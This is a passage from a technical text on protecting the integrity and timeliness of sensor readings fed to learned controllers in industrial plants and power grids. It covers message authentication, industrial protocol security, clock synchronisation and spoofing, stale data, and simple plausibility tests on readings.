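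2. It computes the tag $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$, which depends on the key and on every bit of the message.
3. It sends $m$ and $t$ together.
4. The controller computes the tag again from the message it received and its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, it discards the message.
5. If they match, the controller compares the counter with the last one it accepted, and discards the message unless the new counter is higher.

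An intruder who changes 2.013 to 1.513 cannot work out the matching tag without the key. With a 64-bit tag, a blind guess succeeds about once in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ attempts.

An intruder can record message 4,711 and resend it an hour later without the key, because the old tag is still valid for the old message. The controller detects the replay by checking the counter. It has already accepted message 8,311 by then, so it discards 4,711. The tag has to cover the counter, or the intruder could put a new number on an old reading. Both devices also have to keep their counters through a power cut or agree on a new key afterwards.

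A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. An attacker who delays genuine messages but delivers them in the right order will pass both the authentication check and the counter check. Detecting the delay requires a trusted clock.

In *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security*, Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested tags and counters separately and together on a substation testbed. They used GOOSE messages, which substation devices send to report events and trip circuit breakers. These messages already carry counters, and the researchers wrote rules to check the counters and arrival timing.

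| What the attacker does | Tag only | Counter and timing rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends an old message | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Alters a message and gives it the next counter | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Sends 1,000 false messages a second | Rejected | Rejected at first, then genuine messages rejected too | Rejected |
| Blocks genuine messages | Not noticed | Noticed, messages still lost | Noticed, messages still lost |

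Authentication can expose a forged message, but discarding that message doesn't recover the true reading, so the controller is left with a missing value instead of a false one. If its software then repeats the last good value indefinitely, a tank it is filling can still overflow.

Another weakness of MACs is that any device able to check a tag can also create one. If ten devices share a key, an intruder in one of them can send readings that appear to come from any of the others. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check, but it takes much more computation.

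### Where the signal path has room for a tag

A 4–20 mA loop carries a single current, so it cannot also carry an authentication tag. Anyone with access to the wires can change the current, and the input card will accept the altered value. In the example tank, the PLC is therefore the first device that can authenticate the level. Many older digital protocols also lack authentication, so a receiver accepts any correctly formed message. According to CISA's zero-trust guide, most operational technology networks, which run physical equipment, operate without authentication or encryption.

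A tag covers one exact message. When a PLC scales an integer into metres, or a historian interpolates between stored values, the result is a new message and needs a new tag. A controller that reads from the historian can use this tag to confirm that the historian sent the value, but not to verify what the historian received. To check further back, the plant would have to keep the original message and its tag alongside the converted value.

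Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than twenty years, according to CISA's February guidance, quoted by MeriTalk. OPC UA, a common standard for moving data between PLCs, historians and supervisory software, lets a plant send messages unsecured, signed, or both signed and encrypted. *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026) notes that real installations may mix these or leave encryption off for speed or compatibility.

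The adoption figures come mostly from devices that should not have been on the internet. Bitsight's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* counted 14,220 such devices between June 2024 and June 2025, of which 7,358 accepted anonymous connections. FlowFuse's *OPC UA Protocol Security* (2026) adds that 80 percent of the devices that reported their security modes supported the mode with no security. Devices that support that mode don't necessarily use it, and exposed devices are probably worse managed than most, so these figures can't be applied to plants in general.

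Signing also fails when installers handle keys carelessly. Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, found several hundred devices sharing one security certificate, the file that is supposed to identify a single device. Version 1.05 of the OPC UA standard changes how two devices agree on their keys. One aim, according to Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA*, is forward secrecy, which keeps recorded traffic secret if someone later steals a long-term key. Forward secrecy does little to make sensor readings more accurate.

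DNP3 links control centres to remote stations. The DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* describes it as the most widely used protocol for electricity transmission and distribution in North America. Its Secure Authentication option lets each end verify the other. According to the specification, *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011), the option addresses spoofing, modification and replay but does not encrypt readings. An engineer should check that an installation authenticates measurements as well as commands.

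The formal DNP3 standard is overdue for replacement. IEEE made the current edition (IEEE, 2012) inactive in March 2023, as it does with standards that have gone ten years without revision. It authorised a revision in June 2015, and its *NesCom recommendations* (2025) proposed giving that project until the end of 2027. The Users Group lists a sixth version of Secure Authentication among its recent and current developments, so buyers need to ask which version a device supports and whether the control centre supports the same one.

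IEC 62351 adds security to several power-industry protocols, including IEC 61850, the family of substation standards to which GOOSE belongs. Part 6, which CENELEC adopted as the European standard *EN IEC 62351-6:2020* (2020), covers GOOSE and sampled values, the continuous streams of current and voltage measurements that protection devices rely on. An industry white paper quoted by NettedAutomation (2025) recommends these security extensions but warns that they can slow communication, make faults harder to diagnose and require a system for managing keys.

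Uptake has been especially slow for measurements. Hong, Karnati and colleagues (2022) reported in *Implementation of Secure Sampled Value (SeSV) Messages in Substation Automation System* that authentication for sampled values was still not integrated. A proposal that IEEE hosted in March 2025 would add a part to the standard to protect both kinds of message at the Ethernet level, using methods designed for small devices.

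### The three-millisecond budget

The most urgent GOOSE messages have to arrive within 3 milliseconds, because a late trip command can prolong a fault. That limit includes processing time at the sender and receiver as well as transmission time across the network. Digital signatures proved too slow, so the 2020 edition of Part 6 uses MACs instead.

Herath and colleagues measured the delay added at the receiver, using a modest computer and unoptimised software. Checking the tag took 0.38 ms on average and 0.64 ms at most. Adding the counter and timing rules raised these figures to 0.54 and 0.88 ms. Earlier research they cite found that creating the tag and sending the message take less than 1 ms, so the total extra delay stays below 2 ms. This is within the allowed delay, though an old protection relay may have a much slower processor than the test computer.

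Sampled values are harder to authenticate. A common setting produces 80 samples in each cycle of alternating current, which on a 50 Hz grid means one message every 0.25 ms. Software that needs 0.38 ms to check each message would fall further and further behind. Faster hardware can solve this, but the plant has to buy it if the device doesn't already have it.

Few learned controllers work near these speeds. Two extra milliseconds make no difference to the example tank or to grid agents that wait minutes between snapshots, so speed is a poor reason to leave readings unauthenticated.

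### False readings with valid tags

If the tank's level sensor reads low, the PLC will compute a valid tag for the wrong level and the controller will accept it. The same happens if an intruder changes a transmitter's range setting or firmware, because the transmitter holds the key and will sign the altered readings. An intruder who can write to PLC memory can change a reading before the PLC computes its tag. The zero-trust guide recommends permissions on individual data points in the PLC, which help against this last case.

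Some of the most damaging false readings have come from the sensor itself. Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024), an opinion article, describes the failure of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in December 2005. The conduits holding the level sensors had come loose from the dam, so the sensors read too low. The pumps kept running, the reservoir overflowed and its wall collapsed. In a Florida power station, one faulty voltage sensor caused a controller to swing a turbine's output by 200 megawatts, which disturbed the grid as far away as New England. Neither case involved an attack, and signing the sensors' messages would not have prevented either failure.

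The article also describes a factory that recorded the raw 4–20 mA currents on a separate network and found more than half of its process sensors broken or out of calibration. It calls these currents "ground truth", which overstates their reliability. Comparing the raw current with the operator's display can reveal changes made between the two, but detecting a transducer that was wrong to begin with also requires comparing the current with other measurements or with how the process normally behaves.

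People can cause such errors deliberately. Heat, vibration, magnetic fields and radio interference can all shift the output of some transducers, and someone with access to an instrument can block it, move it or replace it. Protection is mostly physical, such as locked enclosures, shielding, tamper seals and regular inspection. A second instrument that works on a different principle also helps, since the same interference is less likely to shift both by the same amount.

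### Recognising a device by its behaviour

Device fingerprinting is meant to identify equipment by physical traits that are hard to copy. Each sensor has its own noise pattern, and each valve takes a characteristic time to open. The method is attractive for old equipment because it needs no keys and can work with readings the plant already collects. But a data historian that stores only large changes will discard most of the noise needed to fingerprint a sensor.

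In *Time Constant*, Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024) fingerprinted valves and pumps at the Secure Water Treatment testbed. When a valve opens, the downstream flow meter shows both the valve's movement and the time the water takes to reach full flow. In a separate laboratory test, these times distinguished five valves of the same model, with a few overlaps. For the testbed, the researchers built a detector that timed every switching operation and raised an alarm when the times differed too much from normal. They ran it on live data for ten hours while a script attacked the plant.

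| Attack | Attempts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sensors report a constant false value | 29 | 17% |
| Two sensors' readings change places | 39 | 31% |
| A valve or pump receives one false command | 116 | 53% |
| A sensor shows a false curve while a device switches | 53 | 83% |
| Both the device's status and the sensor's curve are false | 117 | 89% |
| A sensor stays at its starting value while a device switches | 62 | 97% |
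| A device switches on and off repeatedly | 105 | 100% |

The detector caught 75 percent of all 521 attempts, but that rate mostly reflects how often the script chose each attack. The detector can only time a device that switches, so Ahmed and colleagues expected it to miss the two attacks at the top of the table, which involve no switching. Some of the single false commands also had no effect, because the valve was already in the commanded position.

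The 17 percent matters most for the tank's controller because a constant false level makes the tank overflow. A learned controller that adjusts a valve in small steps would also leave this detector few full openings to time. The higher rates for false curves apply to attackers who didn't know the normal switching times.

Replayed readings reproduce the fingerprint too, so Ahmed and colleagues added random delays to the valve commands as a watermark. Old recordings would then show the wrong delay. A 5-second delay was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and they found detection reliable only for delays longer than 35 seconds. In the example tank, closing the inflow 35 seconds late could raise the level by 175 mm.

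### Protecting an old plant

Replacing old instruments gives the best coverage, because a new digital transmitter can sign its own readings, but it is expensive. Help Net Security reports that operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes with licence fees on top. The zero-trust guide recommends replacing instruments gradually through ordinary purchasing. Joint buying guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises buyers to look for products that protect the integrity of their data and use open standards. Someone then has to turn on the security features, since plants often disable them to make new equipment work with old.

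Certificates add maintenance that older plants didn't have, because they expire. Operators worry that a device will then reject a critical safety message. According to the guide, signing is safer than full encryption here, because the receiver can still read a signed, unencrypted message after the certificate expires. Allowing this keeps the plant running, but the expiry should raise an alarm so that staff know to renew the certificate.

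When replacement has to wait, a gateway can add authentication to messages from old devices before they cross the wider network. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) uses an OPC UA server this way to collect data from insecure legacy systems and present it through a single secure point. For older serial links in substations, IEEE (2026) published a standard in March that suits small add-on devices placed in the line.

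A gateway does not protect messages between itself and the old equipment. This unprotected link is a metre of cable if the gateway shares a locked cabinet with the PLC, but it may span the whole site if the gateway is in the control room. Anyone who breaks into a gateway can also falsify every reading that passes through it, so two redundant level transmitters should not share a gateway.

A plant that can protect only a few signals should start with those that, in simulation, do the most harm in the least time when falsified. In the Tennessee Eastman tests, the flow meter on feed C would rank well ahead of the reactor pressure sensor. On a power grid, the choice also depends on how the network model relates the meters' readings to each other.

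The engineer should then repeat the simulation, assuming that the protected readings are accurate and that all others can be falsified. A learned controller with dozens of inputs may still respond badly when the unprotected ones are falsified. For those inputs, the zero-trust guide suggests at least monitoring how often each device transmits, since an intruder who adds false messages to the genuine ones will make the device appear to send too many.

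## Clock synchronisation and stale data

A valid tag shows that a reading is genuine, but not when the sensor took it. A level of 2.0 metres may have been right at noon, but it is wrong if the controller treats it as the level at 12:02, and recalibrating the sensor will not help. The level in the example tank can rise 5 mm a second, so a reading two minutes old can miss a rise of 0.6 metres, enough to take the tank from its target level to overflowing.

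A reading can have the wrong time because it arrived late or because the clock that stamped it was wrong. The tank's controller could tolerate a clock error of one second, which would hide a level change of at most 5 mm. On a power grid, an error of less than a ten-thousandth of a second can matter.

### From microseconds to megawatts

The voltage on a grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Power flows along a transmission line mainly because the wave at one end runs slightly ahead of the wave at the other. Engineers measure this lead as a phase angle, with 360 degrees to a cycle. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) record the size and angle of the voltage at distant substations, typically 30 to 60 times a second according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *CAST Technical Bulletin 010* (2025). Each unit measures its angle against its own clock, so a clock error $\Delta t$ produces a phase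 error of

$$\varepsilon = 360\, f\, \Delta t \ \text{degrees}$$

where $f$ is the grid frequency. At 50 Hz, an error of 55.6 microseconds (µs) gives 1 degree.

The power on a line depends on the angle $\delta$ between its ends:

$$P = \frac{V_1 V_2 \sin\delta}{X}$$

On a line with both voltages at 1.0 per unit, a reactance $X$ of 0.1 per unit and a true angle of 5 degrees, the flow is $\sin 5° / 0.1 = 0.87$ per unit. If one clock is off by 55.6 µs in the direction that widens the angle, the calculation uses 6 degrees and gives 1.05 per unit. The estimate is 20 percent too high even though both voltage sensors are accurate. A controller that relieves overloaded lines might then act on an overload that doesn't exist. If both clocks had the same error, the errors would cancel.

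The technical standard for PMUs limits their total vector error to 1 percent. This measure represents the voltage as an arrow whose length is the voltage's size and whose direction is its phase angle. The error is the distance between the tips of the measured and true arrows, divided by the length of the true arrow. If the measured length is exactly right, a 1 percent error corresponds to a phase angle error of 0.573 degrees. *Time Synchronization in the Electric Power System* (2017), by the North American Synchrophasor Initiative (a group of grid companies, vendors and researchers), converts this to a clock error of 26.5 µs at 60 Hz. At 50 Hz it is 31.8 µs.

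A clock error that large would use up the whole limit, leaving no room for instrument errors. Vanfretti, who assessed time sources for PMUs at KTH in Stockholm, concluded that commercial units in the field need much better timing, possibly to within a microsecond. The usual target is 1 µs, which is equivalent to a phase error of 0.018 degrees at 50 Hz.

Measurements that meet the 1 percent limit can also produce a much larger error in a calculated flow. On the line above, a phase error of 0.573 degrees raises the estimate from 0.87 to 0.97, or 11 percent, because the flow depends on a small difference between two angles. An engineer who gives a learned controller flows calculated from PMU data should work out this error for each line.

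### How devices get the time

Most North American PMUs take their time from atomic clocks on GPS satellites, and the receiver corrects for the time the signal took to arrive. NASPI puts the accuracy of satellite time at 60 to 80 billionths of a second and names poor antenna installation as perhaps the most common cause of problems. The signal is about as weak as the light from a 25-watt bulb seen from 10,000 miles, so a nearby transmitter can drown it out (jamming) or imitate it (spoofing). Jamming is easy to notice because the receiver loses the signal. Spoofing is harder to notice because, when NASPI wrote, civilian GPS signals had no authentication and most civilian receivers had no effective defence.

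Satellite timing errors have occurred without an attacker. In 2016, a GPS malfunction shifted timing signals by 13 µs, about 40 percent of the total error allowance at 50 Hz. The Bonneville Power Administration, a grid operator in the north-western United States, lost two 500-kilovolt lines after the US Air Force broadcast bad data while testing a satellite. A cheap receiver accepted the data, and the operator's equipment responded to a false difference between the currents at the two ends of a line. Bonneville now tracks planned tests and uses receivers that recognise them.

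Leap seconds, which timekeepers occasionally add to keep official time in step with the Earth's rotation, also cause errors. In 2015, none of the PMUs streaming data to ISO New England applied the leap second properly. In a test at NIST, the US standards institute, one unit's reported angle was off by 36 degrees for 17 seconds. The test ran at 59.9 Hz, so a one-second error shifted the angle by a tenth of a cycle, or 36 degrees. At exactly 60 Hz, the same error would not have changed the angle, because one second contains a whole number of cycles.

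Computers and PLCs more often get the time over a network. With the Network Time Protocol (NTP), a device sends a request at time $t_1$ on its own clock. The server receives it at $t_2$ and replies at $t_3$, both on the server's clock, and the reply arrives at $t_4$ on the device's clock. The device then estimates how far it is behind the server:

$$\theta = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$$

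The network delay cancels if it is the same in both directions. If the request takes 3 milliseconds and the reply takes 1, the estimate is wrong by half the difference, or 1 millisecond. An attacker can therefore shift a clock by delaying messages in one direction, and authentication will not detect this because the messages are unaltered. NASPI gives NTP's usual accuracy as about 10 milliseconds over the internet and 1 millisecond from a server on the local network. This is accurate enough for the tank but too coarse for comparing phase angles, since 1 millisecond is 18 degrees at 50 Hz.

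The Precision Time Protocol (PTP), standardised as IEEE 1588, uses a similar two-way exchange, but network hardware records when each message leaves and arrives, which removes the variable delays of software time-stamping. Switches that support the protocol also correct for the time a message spends inside them. On a carefully built network at CERN, researchers kept clocks across the site synchronised to within a billionth of a second. On a network with ordinary switches, a busy link can delay messages more in one direction than the other. The resulting error may stay constant for months, and engineers can detect it only by comparing the clocks with an independent time source. PTP devices also choose their master clock partly by the quality each candidate advertises, so a misconfigured or malicious device can become master unless engineers restrict which devices are eligible.

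An NTP or PTP server often gets its time from a satellite receiver. If someone spoofs that receiver, the server will distribute the false time across the network. Ground-based clocks can also fail. NIST (2025) reports that on 6 December 2025 the single caesium clock supplying all the internet time servers at its Gaithersburg campus failed and jumped by about 10 milliseconds. One server detected the problem and suspended its service. A plant that used three Gaithersburg servers for redundancy would still have depended on that one clock.

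Later that month, a long power cut hit NIST's campus in Boulder. NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025) describes the clocks at its other two sites as independent and unaffected. NIST also estimated that Boulder's time had probably shifted by no more than 5 µs, far too little for users of internet time to notice.

### When someone falsifies the time

Researchers have studied false time on grids mostly in simulation. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2012), in *Time Synchronization Attack in Smart Grid*, showed that spoofed GPS could disrupt how grids detect line faults, monitor voltage stability and locate disturbances. False time is more dangerous when equipment acts on the data automatically. For example, a controller that damps power oscillations has to push against each swing at the right moment. NASPI cites research in which false time could make the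 controller mistime its push and strengthen the oscillation. It also describes a Mexican transmission link where generators shut down automatically if the phase angle between the ends exceeds 10 degrees. A false clock could shut them down when nothing is wrong with the line.

Tests that examine one set of readings at a time may miss a gradual change. *Undetectable GPS-Spoofing Attack on Time Series Phasor Measurement Unit Data* (2022) explains that a false time signal can drift so slowly that no single set of angles changes enough to raise an alarm, while the total error keeps growing. *Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grids to GPS Spoofing* (2018) proposes estimating the attack along with the state of the grid. This is possible because a clock error shifts every angle from the same PMU by the same amount, but it requires enough other measurements to separate the clock error from a real change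 on the grid.

In 2017, NASPI advised against using PMUs for automatic control until operators could assure the integrity of the PMUs' timing and measurements. Timing equipment may have improved since then, but anyone who connects a learned controller to PMUs should be able to show how the installation meets that condition.

### How readings become stale

A controller can receive old readings even when the clocks are accurate, often because of features that engineers added deliberately. A PLC runs its program in cycles and reuses the last value if no new message has arrived. Many field devices save bandwidth by reporting only significant changes, so a lack of messages can mean that the value is steady or that the link has failed. When a network is busy, messages wait in buffers, and the receiver may work through a queue of old readings before it reaches the current one. Passing readings through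 a historian adds more delay.

Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, describe tests at Idaho National Laboratory and elsewhere in which industrial equipment kept stale data indefinitely. Most often, the receiving software never reported a sensor as offline while its network connection stayed open, even if no data arrived. Some software restarted its timer when it requested a reading, without waiting for the reply. Both faults are worth checking for when a plant accepts new equipment.

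A learned controller may also have inputs of different ages. The level might be one second old, a flow from the historian one minute old, and a chemical analysis 15 minutes old, as some analyses are in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. During training, the simulator may have supplied all of them for the same instant. Suppose a tank's inflow stopped 20 seconds ago and its outflow is also shut, but the controller still has the old inflow reading. Its inputs now show liquid entering the tank, none leaving, and the level not rising. Each value was correct when it was measured, but the combination is physically impossible and probably never occurred in training.

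One remedy is to hold back newer readings until slower ones arrive, so that all of them describe the same moment. Grid operators do this with data concentrators, which line up PMU readings by timestamp and may discard those that arrive too late. But this makes every reading as old as the slowest one. Engineers can instead give the controller the age of each input and train it with delays measured at the real plant. This avoids the wait, but the controller needs training on many combinations of ages.

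### Experiments with withheld readings

Krotofil and colleagues studied the Tennessee Eastman plant again, this time withholding readings instead of falsifying them. The conventional controllers kept using the last value they had received. An attacker who withholds readings can control the false value only indirectly, by choosing when the reading freezes.

The results are averages over 50 simulated runs with a varying feed. Readings were withheld from their highest or lowest value in each run, which an attacker could only identify with hindsight. Withholding the reactor temperature after its highest value shut the plant down in 39 minutes. Withholding the flow of feed C after its lowest value took 63 minutes, and withholding the reactor pressure took more than eight hours. For feed A, the average was 22 hours, and only five attempts caused a shutdown. When the plant was running steadily,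 withholding the feed A reading never caused a shutdown, and the shutdown times for three other sensors more than doubled.

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) also reports little harm in steady operation, in a laboratory experiment with four connected water tanks. The controller lost 90 percent of the messages from both level sensors and reused the last values it had. The target levels stayed constant, and the real levels hardly changed. The residual rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. Testing for stale data only when the plant is steady will therefore underestimate the harm, so tests should also cover start-ups, changes of target and disturbances.

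The result also depends on what the software does when a reading is missing. Erba (2023), in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, interfered with a simulated drone's motion sensor for one second per flight, with 11 flights for each kind of bad data. The drone's conventional autopilot had a failsafe that lands the drone when sensor readings differ too much from their predicted values.

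| What the autopilot received | Flights in which the failsafe triggered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The last reading, repeated | 11 | All landed |
| A constant default value | 11 | All crashed |
| Random values | 3 | 8 crashed, 3 completed the flight |
| Nothing | 0 | All crashed |

When the last reading was repeated, the failsafe took about five seconds on average to trigger, four seconds after the sensor had started working again. When there was no reading at all, the drone crashed in about four seconds without triggering the failsafe. A drone becomes unstable much faster than a tank or distillation column, so these times don't apply to a plant. But the experiment shows that a check on the values can fail to detect that no values are arriving, which a simple timer would catch.

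### Old information in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout in the United States and Canada affected an estimated 50 million people, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). People made the decisions without a learned controller, and some of their information was hours out of date.

MISO, the organisation that oversaw grid reliability in much of the Midwest, ran a state estimator every five minutes. Shortly after noon, the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, corrected the model and obtained a good result by 13:00, then went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on. Staff noticed this at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped, and the estimator failed again because nobody had linked that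 line's status to the model. An operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was in service. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled soon after 14:14. The rest of its control system kept collecting valid measurements, but operators relied on alarms to notice changes, and an alarm list with no new entries looks the same whether the software has failed or there is nothing to report. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had failed. When other companies phoned about lines tripping, the operators discounted the calls because their own outdated information showed no problem.

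Investigators named these computer failures and the loss of lines that touched overgrown trees as the most important causes. By about 15:46, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been the only way to prevent the blackout, and it may already have been too late. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn operators that the alarm software had stopped.

### Checks on time and age

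The first protection is to timestamp each reading as close to the sensor as possible. If the controller stamps readings when they arrive, a reading that spent a minute in a buffer will look new. For a 4–20 mA transmitter, the PLC or its input card has to add the timestamp. Every later device, including a historian that repeats an old value, should pass on the original timestamp.

The controller can then subtract the timestamp from the current time and reject any reading that is too old. It should also reject readings from the future, which show that a clock is wrong. Each signal needs its own age limit, which the engineer can calculate from the fastest dangerous change in the plant:

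$$a_{\max} = \frac{M - e}{v} - t_r - t_c$$

Here $M$ is the distance from the highest normal reading to the danger point, $e$ is the largest sensor error, $v$ is the fastest possible rise, $t_r$ is the time needed to respond, and $t_c$ is the largest time difference between the clocks.

The example tank overflows 600 mm above its target. Suppose the level normally goes no more than 100 mm above the target, so $M$ is 500 mm. The sensor may be wrong by 50 mm, which leaves 450 mm, and the level can rise that far in 90 seconds at 5 mm a second. Subtracting 30 seconds to close the inflow and 1 second for clock error gives an age limit of 59 seconds. This has no safety margin, so the engineer should set the limit as low as normal communication delays allow. With one sample a second, 10 seconds would be reasonable. A historian that can lag by a minute is unsuitable for this signal.

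The value of $v$ should come from the plant's physical limits, since the fastest rise in the records may not be the fastest possible. In a more complicated plant, the engineer can find the safe time for each signal by withholding that signal in the simulator.

The sequence counters used for authentication also help, because a gap shows that messages have gone missing. But they can't show that messages have stopped altogether. Detecting that requires a heartbeat, a message sent at fixed intervals even when nothing has changed, and a timer that raises an alarm if the next one is late. A heartbeat is essential for devices that report only changes. It should come from the program that reads the sensor, or it may continue after that program has frozen. At FirstEnergy, a heartbeat from the server alone could have continued for a while after the alarm software stalled. A test alarm sent through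 the software every minute would have exposed the failure almost immediately. The PLC also needs a heartbeat from the learned controller, so that it can hand over to the fallback controller if the learned one stops.

All checks on the age of data depend on the clocks, so the plant should compare at least two clocks that can't fail together. A GPS receiver and a PTP server fed by the same antenna don't qualify. Research cited by NASPI recommends two time sources, at least one not based on satellites. The comparison should track the total difference between the clocks as well as sudden jumps, so that it also catches slow drift.

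When the time source fails or the clocks disagree, a holdover oscillator can keep time until staff find the cause. NASPI compared three common types:

| Oscillator | Stays within 1 µs for | Cost in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature-compensated crystal | 10 minutes to 1 hour | $5–25 |
| Oven-controlled crystal | 1 to 8 hours | $50–150 |
| Rubidium | 8 hours to 3 days | $500–1,500 |

The cheapest oscillator would keep the tank's timestamps accurate enough for weeks. A PMU needs one of the better types if repairs could take more than an hour. Holdover works well when a signal disappears, but an oscillator that has synchronised to a false signal will keep the false time. To guard against this, a plant can leave one good oscillator running without satellite corrections and reject any satellite time that moves away from it faster than the oscillator could drift. If that limit is 1 µs an hour,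 a false signal that stays within it would need more than two days to build up a phase error of 1 degree at 50 Hz.

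## Range, rate-of-change and frozen-value tests

A reading can arrive on time from the right device and still be wrong. The simplest tests for such errors need only one sensor's current and recent readings. They take a few lines of code in the PLC, and an alarm points to a particular sensor.

### Electrical and physical range

Suppose the example tank's transmitter represents levels from 0 to 3 metres as a 4–20 mA signal, so a change of 1 mA means a change of 187.5 mm. An empty tank gives 4 mA and a broken wire gives 0 mA, so the PLC can tell them apart.

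NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, standardised the use of currents outside the normal range in its recommendation NE 43. According to Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, a current between 3.8 and 20.5 mA is a measurement, while a current of 3.6 mA or less, or 21.0 mA or more, signals a fault. A transmitter that detects a fault in itself can report it by setting its current to a fault value. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) announced an edition that adds a safety margin for detecting the signal and covers how devices behave during start-up. Instrumentation Tools' *What is NAMUR NE43?* advises waiting until the fault current has lasted four seconds, to avoid false alarms. The tank's level can rise 20 mm in that time, which is acceptable.

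Fault currents vary by manufacturer. Instrumentation Tools gives examples of 3.75 mA and 3.6 mA for a low fault signal, and 21.75 mA and 23 mA for a high one. A fault signal of 3.75 mA falls between the NE 43 bands, and a PLC that only scaled it would report a level of −47 mm. Engineers should check each transmitter's setting and treat currents between the bands as suspect.

The fault bands reveal only broken circuits and faults that the transmitter can diagnose. A blocked pressure port, for example, still produces a current in the normal range. The next test is whether the scaled value is physically possible. The tank has a target level of 2.0 metres and overflows at 2.6, so a reading above 2.6 or below zero cannot be a true level.

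The US ocean-observing programme's manual for water-level gauges (IOOS, 2021) uses two ranges. A reading outside the range the sensor can produce fails, while one outside a narrower range chosen by the operator is only marked as suspect. The difference matters near the top of the tank, where a reading of 2.65 metres could mean a faulty sensor or an overflow. The controller can stop using the reading, but the high-level alarm must still sound.

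### How fast a reading may change

The tank's level rises by at most 5 mm a second, and the noise in the difference between two readings is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or 2.8 mm. A three-sigma test must therefore allow a rise over $n$ seconds of

$$R(n) = v\,n + 3\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 5n + 8.5 \ \text{mm}$$

where $v$ is the fastest possible rise in millimetres per second. The allowance for noise stays the same however long the window is, so a longer window gives a tighter limit per second:

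| Window | Largest allowed rise | Per second | Time to catch a reading that climbs 7 mm a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 13.5 mm | 13.5 mm | Only by chance |
| 10 seconds | 58.5 mm | 5.9 mm | 9 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 308.5 mm | 5.1 mm | 45 seconds |

The longest window cannot replace the others, because a sudden false jump of 300 mm in a still tank would pass it. Running all three takes almost no computation.

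The fall limit is 3 mm a second, so the one-second test allows a drop of 11.5 mm. In a still tank, noise alone exceeds a one-second limit about twice a day, nearly always the downward one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many false alarms the plant can tolerate from all its checks together.

Because the rate-of-change test doesn't use the flow meters, it has to allow the fastest possible rise even when the inflow is shut. In a still tank, it catches a false upward jump of 10 mm about 11 percent of the time. The earlier test, which compared the level with a prediction from the flow meters and used a threshold of 8.5 mm, caught about 70 percent of these jumps.

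A failed rate test also doesn't show which of the two readings is wrong, as IOOS points out. Its manual therefore adds a spike test, which compares each reading with the average of the readings just before and after it. This test identifies a single bad value, but only after the next reading arrives.

Another method is to compare each new reading with the last one that passed. The allowed change must grow with the time since that reading, or one genuine change could make the test reject a healthy sensor forever. But if the sensor acquires a bias of 50 mm, the allowance exceeds 50 mm after nine seconds and the reading passes again with the bias still present. The alarm should therefore stay on until someone has checked the sensor.

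Slowly growing errors pass range, rate-of-change and frozen-value tests. Suppose a tank's level sensor reads too low, and the error grows by 1 mm each second. The controller adds liquid to compensate, so the reading stays near 2.0 metres while the true level rises 1 mm a second. The reading is in range, hardly moves and has normal noise. After ten minutes, it is 0.6 metres too low and the tank overflows.

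Tighter thresholds would not help, because this reading changes no faster than one from a well-controlled tank. IOOS says that real-time tests cannot detect gradual sensor drift. Detecting it requires other information, such as readings from the flow meters or an independent level switch.

### Frozen values and abnormal noise

A stuck reading can lie well within the normal range. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an attack on the Secure Water Treatment testbed that holds a tank's level reading at 790 mm to damage a pump. Faults also freeze readings, and a stuck gauge contributed to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

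The simplest frozen-value test counts identical readings in a row. In an IOOS example, three equal readings are suspect and five are a failure, for gauges that typically report every six minutes. In the tank, the five-reading limit would raise roughly 50 false alarms a day if the PLC rounds the level to whole millimetres, even with 2 mm of noise. Ten identical readings in a row would occur by chance only about once in three months, and ten readings take ten seconds.

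A stuck signal isn't always constant. On 2 October 2015, the tide at Wachapreague, Virginia, rose above the highest level the local gauge could measure. The gauge's output flattened near its maximum but still varied slightly. IOOS uses this record to show why a frozen-value test needs a suitable tolerance.

Measuring the noise directly catches more of these cases. The standard deviation of the differences between successive readings, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, estimates the sensor's noise. A tank that fills steadily for a minute shifts only the average of these differences, but it makes the standard deviation of the level itself large. Over 60 readings, the estimate will rarely be more than 0.7 mm from the true 2 mm, so limits of 1 and 3 mm are practical.

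Too little noise can mean that sediment is blocking the port or that someone has turned up the transmitter's damping. Too much suggests a loose connection or electrical interference. A replay of genuine readings has the right amount of noise, so it will pass this test.

Some signals stay constant during normal operation. A flow meter behind a closed valve reads zero for hours, and a pump's status may not change all day. For such signals, a frozen-value test needs data on the state of the equipment or on how long each state normally lasts.

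### Limits from physics and limits from past data

The tank's rate limit comes from its floor area and the largest possible flows. Other signals have similar limits; a 500-kilowatt heater, for example, can warm 20 cubic metres of water by at most 0.36 °C a minute. These limits hold during start-up and shutdown and change only when the equipment does. They are also loose, because plants rarely run at their physical extremes.

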